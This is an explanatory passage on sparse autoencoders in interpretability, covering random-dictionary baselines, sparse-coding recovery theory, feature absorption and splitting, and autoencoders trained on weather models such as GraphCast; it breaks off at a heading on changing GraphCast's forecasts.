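The following results are for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on average. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
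| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also had a mean explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. The score measured how accurately a language model used the explanation to separate 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random texts that don't. Random texts make this fairly easy. An explanation such as "words for measurements" would score well even if the latent responded to only a few of those words, because a random text usually contains none of them. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

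Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their evidence is convincing for probing. The frozen decoder's atoms are random, yet it scores only 0.03 below the trained autoencoder, about as much as the trained autoencoder's score varied between three training runs. With tens of thousands of latents, one will usually correlate with any common concept, so a good probing score can't prove that the atoms point in meaningful directions.

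The conclusion is weaker for the other tests. The paper's summary takes the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all of them. The fully trained autoencoders were also significantly better in all 30 statistical comparisons for reconstructing activations, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5 rather than 0, because an edit that changes nothing would leave all the other facts intact and still score about that much. One of the frozen decoders on Llama 3 8B confirms this. It explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, but still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained autoencoders scored only about 0.53 on that model and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma, so neither the trained nor the random versions edited facts well in either place. In layer 12 of Gemma, where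 the test works, the frozen decoder scored 0.55 and the trained autoencoder 0.72, so the frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained one's gain over 0.5.

This leaves the soft-frozen decoder as the main evidence that random atoms are good enough for editing, and its atoms are not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. We can write such an atom as

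0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

where the two directions are at right angles. Its cosine similarity with a feature that lies along the learned direction is then 0.6. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The atom can therefore be almost 30 times closer to a real feature than chance would put it.

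Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any soft-frozen atom being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but irrelevant if partial alignment is enough. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. However, even this limit allows a learned component of 0.31, so the test is inconclusive.

The results for the soft-frozen decoder are compatible with two explanations. Training may add little to a large random dictionary, or it may store the important information in the part of each atom that it can change. Measuring how much each atom's learned component contributes to the edits would help distinguish them. Korznikov and colleagues favour the first explanation but present it as a hypothesis. They also describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders rather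 than a rejection of the method.

Their comparison of image features was less systematic. They looked at latents from trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Some of the trained latents from two layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many from two other layers were ambiguous.

### How much sparsity explains

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) directly compares raw coordinates, learned latents and latents with random atoms. It uses vectors derived from satellite data that describe ten-metre squares of the Earth's surface. Those from the model AlphaEarth have 64 coordinates, and the autoencoder used for the comparison has 1,024 latents, with 16 active on average. The coordinates are outputs of the model rather than hidden neurons, but they have the same problem of mixed meanings.

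The researchers had maps of land cover, roads and other features, which they sorted into 20 groups of concepts. They counted a coordinate or latent as aligned with a group if its value separated at least one class in that group from other places with an AUROC of 0.65 or more. The median raw coordinate aligned with 12 groups, while 88% of the latents aligned with at most one.

This is weaker support for latents than it first appears, because most of them aligned with no group. A frozen decoder with random atoms also gave similarly selective latents, so Benson and colleagues attribute the selectivity to sparsity rather than to the learned dictionary.

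Suppose a latent fires in a fraction q of the forest squares and nowhere else. If ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.5 + q/2, so it needs to fire in at least 30% of forest squares to reach 0.65. But with 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent fires in only 1.6% of all squares, so it can cover 30% of a class only if that class makes up about 5% of the data or less. A latent that identifies one kind of forest perfectly may therefore count as aligned with no group, and few latents can align with many groups, whatever their atoms are.

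The same caution applies to language models. A unit that fires rarely has fewer opportunities to respond to unrelated things, so a short description can cover more of its behaviour. This probably explains part of the gap between latents and neurons in the 2023 ratings. That part of the gap reflects a real difference in how easily the units can be described, but it doesn't show that a description refers to something that functions as one thing in the network's computation.

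Learning the dictionary did improve reconstruction. Trained autoencoders left one eighth as much of the variance in the AlphaEarth vectors unexplained as the one with random atoms. Using 16 values per square, they also reconstructed the vectors better than the 16 raw coordinates with the largest variance. This comparison favours the autoencoder, because it can use a different 16 of its 1,024 latents for each square, while the raw coordinates were always the same. The choice of latents can carry about 116 bits of information in addition to their values.

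### Usefulness compared with simpler methods

A latent with a clear meaning may still not be the best tool for a practical task. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, including the probing and editing tests above. Small differences between two designs on the probing test are hard to interpret, because a random dictionary comes within 0.03 of a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions alongside every new design and reporting the gap on each test.

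Comparisons with methods that don't use an autoencoder matter more to anyone deciding whether to train one. Sparse autoencoders performed poorly in several such comparisons in 2025. A study of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, reported in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Korznikov and colleagues cite a study of probing by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

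It would be surprising if a sparse autoencoder beat an ordinary probe on a probing task, where researchers already know the concept and have labelled examples of it. The probe can use these labels to find the best direction for exactly that concept, while the autoencoder has to learn its directions without information about which concept will be tested. The autoencoder's advantage should appear when researchers don't know what to look for, as with the Hebrew latent, which they would not have found from a list of neurons. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to study how language models reason and why some become misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions.

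This defence drops the claim that sparse autoencoders detect known concepts and keeps only the claim that they are a source of hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommended the same role for constructed pictures of neurons. To test the narrower claim, researchers would need to count how many discoveries made with latents survive an independent check, and how many they could have made by a method that needs fewer resources.

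### The case for neurons

Together, a layer's neurons describe it completely, an advantage that ratings of single units don't measure. Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's improvement to the model's predictions. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents for 512 neurons, preserved 94.5%. Someone who understood all 4,096 latents would have read eight times as many descriptions as there are neurons and would still miss about a fifth of what the layer contributes.

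The original comparison also used a very small model, whose neurons may have been unusually hard to read. In larger language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond only to French or to one programming language. Explanations of neurons can improve too. Heap and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which a model wrote several explanations for each neuron from different sets of examples. The researchers then used the best explanations to train a small, inexpensive explainer model. Comparing latents explained with the newest methods to neurons explained with older ones would exaggerate the difference between them.

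Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, made the most direct challenge in 2025, when they claimed that language-model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis. A circuit is the set of units that together produce a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. If the claim is right, a fairly small share of the neurons can account for such a behaviour, and researchers don't need to train a separate dictionary to find the circuit.

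This is consistent with the 2023 ratings, because a circuit can consist of a few neurons that each have several meanings. But it weakens one of the main reasons for preferring latents, which is that connections between such neurons are ambiguous. For a specific input, the context removes much of this ambiguity. If the picture shows a cat, it matters little that the neuron also responds to cars.

The ambiguity returns when researchers want a rule that holds for all inputs, for example that a certain neuron is active only when a model is planning to deceive someone. A neuron with a second meaning would raise false alarms. A latent might avoid them, but only if it stands for one thing and doesn't miss any cases, and neither a high explanation score nor a good reconstruction can establish that.

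## When a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features

A latent can be correct only if there is a true feature for it to match. Sparse coding researchers assume that a fixed dictionary of true features generated the data, and study when a learning method would find that dictionary. Nobody knows whether real networks have one, but the assumption lets them prove when recovery succeeds and construct cases in which it fails.

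### Two nested problems

The sparse generative model assumes that every activation vector has the form

x = D\*z

where D\* is the true dictionary and z is a sparse code with at most k nonzero entries. Researchers can observe x, but they know neither D\* nor z. Model recovery means learning a dictionary D that matches D\*. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, describe this as one problem inside another. In its classical form, both parts minimise the same quantity:

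½‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

R is a penalty that favors sparse codes, such as the L1 penalty. Classical dictionary learning alternates between two steps. It solves the inner problem by finding the best code for each input with the atoms fixed, then works on the outer problem by improving the atoms for the whole dataset with the codes fixed.

A sparse autoencoder has the same two parts. Its decoder contains D, and its encoder supplies z. The encoder applies one learned formula to every input instead of searching for the best code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortised inference. Training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it produces each code in a single pass. The disadvantage is that this code may differ from the one a search would find.

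Even perfect learning can determine D\* only up to the order and scale of its atoms. Swapping two atoms along with their latents leaves the data unchanged, as does doubling an atom's length while halving its latent's value. Fixing every atom's length at one leaves only the sign of its scale undetermined, and requiring non-negative codes settles the sign. The order remains arbitrary, but it affects only how the atoms are numbered.

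Without sparsity, far more would remain undetermined. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that replacing D\* with D\*M and z with M⁻¹z leaves x unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Sparsity rules out most choices of M because they turn sparse codes into dense ones. If all combinations of up to k features can occur, the only matrices that keep every code sparse are those that reorder and rescale its entries.

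### When a code is unique

Suppose we already know D\*. Recovering z is then possible only if no other sparse code gives the same x. A sufficient condition, which David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003, is

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms.

The condition follows from a short argument. If two different codes with at most k nonzero entries give the same x, subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2k nonzero numbers, and the atoms weighted by these numbers add up to zero. If the largest of these numbers in absolute value has size c, the other atoms must cancel a contribution of size c along the direction of its atom. Each of them can contribute at most μc in that direction, and there are at most 2k − 1 of them, so cancellation requires (2k − 1)μ to be at least 1. Two such codes therefore can't exist if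 (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, which rearranges to the condition.

In the three-feature example, the directions are 120 degrees apart, so μ is 0.5 and k must be below 1.5. The condition therefore guarantees a unique code only when a single feature is active. With two active features, there really is a second code. Features 1 and 2 together produce

(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)

which is exactly minus the direction of feature 3. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation vector, and the second is sparser.

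Requiring codes to be non-negative rules out the second code and makes every pair of features identifiable. The three directions add up to zero, so two codes give the same vector only if they differ by the same amount in all three entries. A code with at most two active features has at least one zero entry. Raising all three entries would make all three features active, and lowering them would make the zero entry negative, so no other non-negative code with at most two active features gives the same vector. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders usually produce non-negative codes, so the general condition is stricter than they need in this case.

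When all three features are active, their strengths can't be recovered from the activation vector alone. Cui and colleagues count their earlier example, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), as a failure of the autoencoder, but (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation vector, so no method could tell from that vector which was the original. Their example of shrinking has the same problem. Two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0. The activation vector contains only the difference between the two strengths, so this is the best possible answer. By contrast, a better encoder could recover the code (1, 1, 0).

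For a dictionary of realistic size, the condition guarantees very little. The GPT-2 autoencoder described earlier has 131,072 atoms in 768 dimensions. The coherence of that many directions is at least about 0.036 however they are arranged, so the condition allows at most 14 active latents, but this autoencoder uses 32. If the directions were random, the coherence would be about 0.23 and the condition would allow only two.

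These limits are so low because the condition has to hold in the worst case. Compressed sensing gives higher limits by requiring only that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Random dictionaries very probably have this property once the number of dimensions reaches a constant multiple of k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that about 920 dimensions are enough. If the readout may use only weighted sums, as a linear probe does, their estimate rises to about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which is between these two estimates.

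These estimates set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so only their rough size is meaningful. They also assume random directions, which training need not produce. Still, the gap between the estimates shows that a network could represent every feature linearly even when no linear readout could recover them all.

### When the dictionary is unique

Recovering D\* is harder than recovering z when D\* is known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues summarise classical results showing that the data can determine the dictionary if the codes are sparse and varied enough. Variety is necessary because features that always occur together at the same relative strengths look like a single feature. If every input with feature 1 also had an equal amount of feature 2, no algorithm could distinguish the two features from a single atom along (0.5, 0.87).

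Even if only one dictionary fits the data, training may not find it. According to Tolooshams and colleagues, all existing theory of sparse coding assumes that learning starts close to the true dictionary, and they know of no guarantee for a random start. Practical autoencoders start at random, so the theory doesn't yet explain why they have succeeded on artificial data.

### An encoder with several steps

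An encoder can come closer to a real search by repeating a simple step. Tolooshams and colleagues use this encoder in their experiments with known dictionaries:

z_t = JumpReLU(z_{t−1} − αDᵀ(Dz_{t−1} − x))

The encoder starts with all latents at zero. In each pass, Dz_{t−1} − x is the current reconstruction minus the input. Multiplying by Dᵀ takes the dot product of this difference with every atom, which determines how to change each latent to reduce the error. α sets the size of the change, and JumpReLU then sets small and negative values to zero. Researchers call such an encoder unrolled because each repetition of the algorithm becomes a layer of the network.

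If the code starts at zero, the first pass gives JumpReLU(αDᵀx), the output of an ordinary one-step encoder. Later passes correct its mistakes. Suppose feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, so the activation vector is (0.8, 0.35). Its dot products with the three atoms are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. With α = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the code develops as follows.

| Pass | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
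|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0 |

The first pass misses feature 2 because interference from feature 1 makes its dot product negative. But latent 1 accounts for only (0.8, 0) of the input, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.35). The dot product of this remainder with atom 2 is 0.3, so the second pass turns latent 2 on. Further passes approach the correct code, (1, 0.4, 0). A one-step encoder can't make this correction because it computes each latent without using the values of the others.

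### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an encoder returns and the best code a search could find. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-step encoder must have this gap whenever the layer has fewer dimensions than features and two or more features can be active at once. This holds even if the conditions of compressed sensing are met, so that a search would recover the true code.

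The reason is the same as in the triangle, where the encoder calculates three sums from only two numbers, so the sums can't vary independently as the true codes do. The theorem is about getting every possible code right and doesn't give the size of the gap. If nearly all inputs contain only one feature, the average error may be tiny.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data generated from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They scored each method by matching its learned latents with the true features and averaging the correlations. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding with a separate search for every input scored over 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary. The gap was wider in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active at a time.

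O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2, where the true features are unknown. An autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder got a median explanation score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both an ordinary autoencoder and an iterative search. The search had been best on artificial data, and they suspect that they had not tuned it well enough for GPT-2. The result weakens the worry that a more powerful encoder will find features people can't interpret. But it can't show whether such an encoder extracts information the network itself can't use, which was Bricken and colleagues' other worry.

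Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that replacing a sparse autoencoder's encoder isn't enough if the learned dictionary stays the same. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, a fast search algorithm, and tested it on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. For example, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size they tested. It did worse with the autoencoder's dictionary because many atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the main difficulty.

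The encoder can still contribute to the problem, because the atoms adapt to its codes during training and its systematic errors can distort the dictionary. Using a better search after training can't correct that. Learning the dictionary with FISTA from the start gave better atoms in small tests, but it also failed when there were many features. So far, no method reliably learns a large dictionary, even on artificial data where a correct dictionary is known to exist.

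On activations from Pythia-70M, per-input search with a learned dictionary was the only method trained without labels that beat probing the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it outperformed TopK autoencoders on all eight probing datasets. These results are practically encouraging, but the experiments with random dictionaries showed that a dictionary can score well on probing without having the right atoms.

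### Recovery when features are extremely rare

Cui and colleagues studied which dictionary an ordinary sparse autoencoder should learn. They assume that features are independent, equally common and mixed linearly, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Their autoencoder uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no biases or L1 penalty.

Their positive result concerns the limit in which features become so rare that almost no input contains two of them. The true directions then minimise the reconstruction error, and the codes are correct, as they were for single features in the triangle. They also argue that this solution is unique, up to the order of the latents, if the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as features. In an experiment with artificial data, individual latents responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer, which agrees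 with the theory.

Cui and colleagues also state that the true directions remain optimal at any level of sparsity if they form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This is correct for opposite pairs but not for the triangle. When two features in the triangle are active at equal strength, the one-step encoder's reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Slightly increasing all the weights reduces the error for these pairs but adds a small error for single features. If each feature is fully present in 10% of inputs, increasing the weights by 1.3% reduces the expected error by almost 3%. The proof shows only that the errors average out to zero, which isn't enough to establish a minimum. Their broader conclusion still holds, because no one-step encoder can handle pairs of features in the triangle correctly.

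Another of their results explains why training on reconstruction can go wrong. If e is the difference between the true code and the learned one, and the learned atoms are correct, the reconstruction error is

‖De‖² = ‖e‖² + eᵀ(DᵀD − I)e

I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term on the right is the error in the code, which is the error researchers care about. The second term depends on the overlaps between atoms and can be negative, which makes the reconstruction error smaller than the error in the code. For example, when the triangle's encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), the error in the code is 0.5 but the reconstruction error is 0.25.

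Their remedy gives each entry of the activation vector its own weight in the reconstruction error. Entries that mix many features get less weight, because their overlaps do more to hide errors. Nobody knows how mixed an entry is in a real network, so Cui and colleagues use variance as a proxy, giving more weight to entries that vary more. On artificial data with fairly common features, this brought the codes closer to the truth. In Pythia-160M, it raised the average explanation score across 12 layers from 76.1% to 79.8%. Only the improvement on artificial data is evidence of better recovery, because the Pythia score measures how accurately a language model can describe the latents, and randomised networks can also score well.

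### Splitting and absorption

Language models often violate the assumption of independent features. The token "short" starts with S, so a feature for this word never occurs without the more general feature for words beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that such hierarchies cause absorption. A latent may seem to detect words that begin with S but not activate on "short", because the latent for "short" already includes the S direction in its atom. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

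*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes absorption with a small model in which the general and specific features are at right angles. As with features 1 and 2 of the triangle, the L1 penalty favours a merged latent. If both features have strength 1, two separate latents give a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for the pair has the value √2 and gives about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the absorbed one has the lower loss.

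A perfect encoder would not change this, since both codes in the calculation are already exact. The true dictionary scores worse because the specific feature never appears alone, so the data lack the variety that recovery requires. An atom for "short" that includes the S direction even correctly describes the network's activations for this word. It becomes a problem when someone uses the other latent to detect words that begin with S.

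Splitting happens when several latents replace a single, more general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. In the simplest case, the new latents all have the same atom as the old one, but each is active on a different part of the data. The reconstruction, the number of active latents and the L1 penalty all stay the same, so the loss is the same with one latent or three. If the atoms also differ slightly to suit commas or question marks, the reconstruction improves, and splitting lowers the loss.

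Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, nevertheless attribute much of the failure to the encoder. They found that making codes sparser usually worsened several problems at once, including splitting, absorption and dead latents. These problems became much less severe when they replaced the shared encoder, partly or completely, with a separate search for each input. Because a full search takes a lot of compute, they propose a compromise that groups related latents by the angles between them.

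In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption arise because nothing in training forces the autoencoder to use the same latent for the same feature in different inputs. They therefore add a term to the loss that rewards such consistency. Their diagnosis is almost the opposite of that of Sun and colleagues, who want the codes for different inputs to depend less on a shared formula.

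Both remedies could work, since the encoder and the loss can each contribute to the problem. But the calculation for "short" suggests that better encoding alone can't remove absorption as long as absorption lowers the loss. An experiment could test this by generating data from a known hierarchy and starting both kinds of encoder from the true dictionary. If the atoms drifted towards the absorbed solution even with an exact search, the loss would be the cause.

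### Different runs and different latents

If one true dictionary exists and training finds it, two autoencoders trained from different random weights should learn the same latents, though possibly in a different order. In practice, they often learn different ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two such autoencoders can share as few as about 30% of their latents.

If two runs share 30% of their latents, the other 70% may still be correct. If a network has a million features and an autoencoder has 100,000 latents, two runs could find largely different sets of correct features. But they could also divide the same features differently or find directions that only suit the training data. To tell these cases apart, researchers could train a much larger autoencoder and see whether it contains both sets, but this would be weak evidence because a large dictionary can also contain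 many unnecessary variants.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research should prioritise consistency between runs. This is sensible, especially when someone bases a claim about a model on a single latent. But consistency can't prove that a latent is correct, because every run may make the same mistake if the loss favours absorption.

Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided into smaller parts. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether the units could be divided by training a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms of the first. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, they could often approximate a single latent as a combination of a few more basic ones.

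The sparsity penalty encourages latents that combine features, for example one latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A smaller dictionary has no room for every combination, so it is more likely to contain the parts. The dictionary size that researchers choose therefore partly determines which units they find. This is acceptable for many purposes, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to count a network's features or claim to have found all of them.

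### Features that don't fit the encoder

Everything so far assumes that the true features are directions with strengths. The type of encoder adds further assumptions about where the inputs with a given feature lie. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder responds to every input on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it.

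TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so which latents are active depends instead on the angles between inputs. Without biases, doubling an activation vector doubles every latent's value before the selection. TopK then selects the same k latents, so it can't separate two features that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. A JumpReLU latent with a suitable threshold could respond only to the more distant one. The choice of encoder would then determine which of the two features researchers report.

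Neither type suits a feature that forms a curve, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. An autoencoder with seven atoms, one for each day, would reconstruct all seven points perfectly with one active latent each. Every latent would have a clear meaning, with top examples that all mention its day. But the list of latents would not show that Sunday lies next to Monday, and the network may use that ordering to work out which day comes next.

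A continuous quantity, such as the time of day, is harder to recover. Suppose it lies on a circle of radius one and the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time. With 12 evenly spaced atoms, no point is more than 15 degrees from an atom, and the largest squared error is about 0.067. With 24 atoms, it falls to about 0.017. Adding more evenly spaced atoms always reduces this error, so the data don't determine how many there should be. If times are evenly distributed, rotating the whole set by any angle also leaves the average error unchanged. Even when training succeeds, two runs could therefore return entirely different latents, and a larger dictionary would appear to split the latents of a smaller one.

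Tolooshams and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that activations may be sums of points from several manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. If so, researchers would need to recover each shape and the point's position on it, and a list of atoms could only approximate these. Researchers could look for groups of latents whose atoms lie along a curve and which activate one after another as some quantity changes. Such curves might explain some of the apparent splitting and disagreement between runs, but nobody has established how much.

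### Reconstruction without recovery

A good reconstruction shows that the learned atoms can produce the observed activation vectors. Recovery also requires the atoms to match the true features, and a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the activations better than the correct one.

For example, suppose the triangle's three features are independent and each is fully present in half of the inputs. One autoencoder has the true directions as atoms and uses a one-step encoder with the same directions. The other has four atoms, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and its encoder assigns the positive and negative parts of each neuron's value to separate latents.

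| Dictionary | Features with a matching atom | Average active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | 3 of 3 | 1.125 | 87.5% |
| Four axis directions | 1 of 3 | 1.25 | 100% |

The second autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly and uses only slightly more latents, so someone who didn't know the true features would probably choose it. But its atoms are just the positive and negative directions of the layer's two neurons, the same polysemantic units it was supposed to replace.

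## Sparse autoencoders inside weather and physics models

Some neural networks now predict weather and fluid flow well enough to be used in place of slow numerical simulations, and researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. These autoencoders work in the same way as those for language models. Each network has one activation vector for each point of a mesh or patch of a grid, and the autoencoder encodes each vector separately, without being given its location or neighbours. So if a latent's values form a ring around a storm on a map, that pattern comes from the network, not the autoencoder.

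Physics gives researchers a way to check latents that language doesn't. They can calculate a quantity such as vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at a point, and compare it with a latent at every place and time. They can also test whether an altered forecast still conserves mass. But a close match only shows that the latent and the quantity vary together. A hurricane has low pressure, strong winds, heavy rain and high vorticity in roughly the same place, so a latent that follows one of these will follow the others too. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its activations.

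### Are these networks neural operators?

A neural operator is a network that maps one function, such as a temperature field, to another. Tolooshams and colleagues describe it as a network with a lifting step, which sends the input to more channels, layers that compute integrals over the function's domain, and a projection back to the output. Coarse and fine grids approximate the same integral, so the network can work at different resolutions. None of the networks in the following studies meets this strict definition.

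| Network | Type | Each vector belongs to | Entries per vector | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Graph network | A mesh node | 512 | 4,096 |
| MeshGraphNet | Graph network | A mesh node | 128 | 1,024 |
| SONNY | Transformer | A patch of the grid | 384 | 1,024 |
| Walrus | Transformer | A patch of the grid | 2,816 | 22,528 |

A graph network passes messages between neighbouring nodes. GraphCast always uses the same mesh. MeshGraphNet accepts different meshes, but it passes messages only nine times, so halving the distance between nodes also halves the distance that information can travel. SONNY uses a fixed grid. Walrus comes closest to being a neural operator, because it adapts to data of different resolutions and its attention layers resemble integrals. But it always divides a two-dimensional flow into 32 patches per axis, so finer data put more values in each patch without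 adding patches.

Tolooshams and colleagues also extended the sparse autoencoder so that its atoms can be functions instead of vectors. No published study appears to apply such an autoencoder to the activations of a neural operator, so it is unknown whether it would describe such a network better than an ordinary one.

### What GraphCast's latents respond to

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as inputs. It learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

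In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran GraphCast for a single step on snapshots taken every six hours over 40 years. For each snapshot, they collected one vector from each of the 40,962 mesh nodes at layer 8 of 16, for a total of 2.39 billion vectors. Their main TopK autoencoder keeps 32 latents active per node.

The global averages of many latents rose and fell in cycles of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. One latent fired in dry regions in the early morning, another in rainforests during the day, and a third in the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two latents tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts.

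The sea-ice result may only reflect the season, because almost anything that follows the polar winter would also rise and fall with the ice. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A stricter test would compare the same date in different years to check whether the latents follow unusually large or small amounts of ice.

They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its latents had daily and seasonal cycles too, which must come from the weather data. The 20 strongest latents of the random network mostly marked particular regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked more like weather. They compared the two by looking at maps. A numerical comparison would be more convincing, because Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores for trained and random language models can overlap.

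To study extreme weather, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and blocking events (stationary weather patterns). They trained a classifier on one latent at a time and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that are flagged. The best latent for cyclones scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single coordinate of GraphCast's own vectors. The best coordinate for atmospheric rivers scored 0.30, and all but one of the autoencoders did better. No latent scored above 0.1 for blocking events.

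The large gap for cyclones partly reflects how rare cyclones are. About 10,000 nodes lie outside a cyclone for every node inside one. A detector that flagged 90% of the cyclone nodes and only 1% of the others would raise more than 100 false alarms for every correct flag, and its F1 score would be just under 0.02. A latent that is off at nearly all nodes avoids most of these false alarms. The coordinate may therefore carry much information about cyclones despite its low score.

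The coordinates are also a weak point of comparison because there was little reason to expect them to have individual meanings. They come from a running total like a transformer's residual stream.

### Comparing latents with measured cyclones

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained new autoencoders with much the same settings. They compared the latents with records of 205 cyclones at 2,115 times in 2018 and 2019, then selected the latent that best matched the storms' positions. The records gave each storm's centre and the extent of its gale-force winds, and the air pressure came from ERA5.

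| Property | How they compared it with the latent | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | F1 overlap between the storm's area and the nodes where the latent is on | 0.512 |
| Pressure pattern | Rank correlation between the latent's value and how far pressure is below normal | 0.644 |
| Intensity | Latent's peak minus the storm's peak pressure drop, each on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.180 |

The latent indicates a storm's location better than its strength. A latent that never fired would have a typical intensity error of 0.252, so this one removed at most 29% of that error. It also worked best on mature storms. While Hurricane Dorian was forming in 2019, the latent was weak and patchy. The overlap reached 0.846 on 1 September, then declined near the end of the storm's life, when the latent faded before the cyclone did.

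Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on layer 8 from different random starting weights. The best latent's median overlap ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the runs, and the main result comes from the most successful one. In one run, the latent that best matched position was not the best match for pressure. A looser pattern did recur, with several latents related to position and fewer related to both position and pressure. Liu and colleagues note that this pattern might arise because the storms' properties vary together, not because of how GraphCast represents them.

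For each layer, Liu and colleagues took the latent that best matched the cyclones' current positions and compared the same values with the storms six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, the values matched the later positions better than the current ones, and from layer 9 the same was true of the pressure pattern. We would expect this if the layers gradually turn the present state into a forecast. However, Liu and colleagues didn't change any activations, so they describe their results as "correspondence rather than use".

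### Changing GraphCast's forecasts

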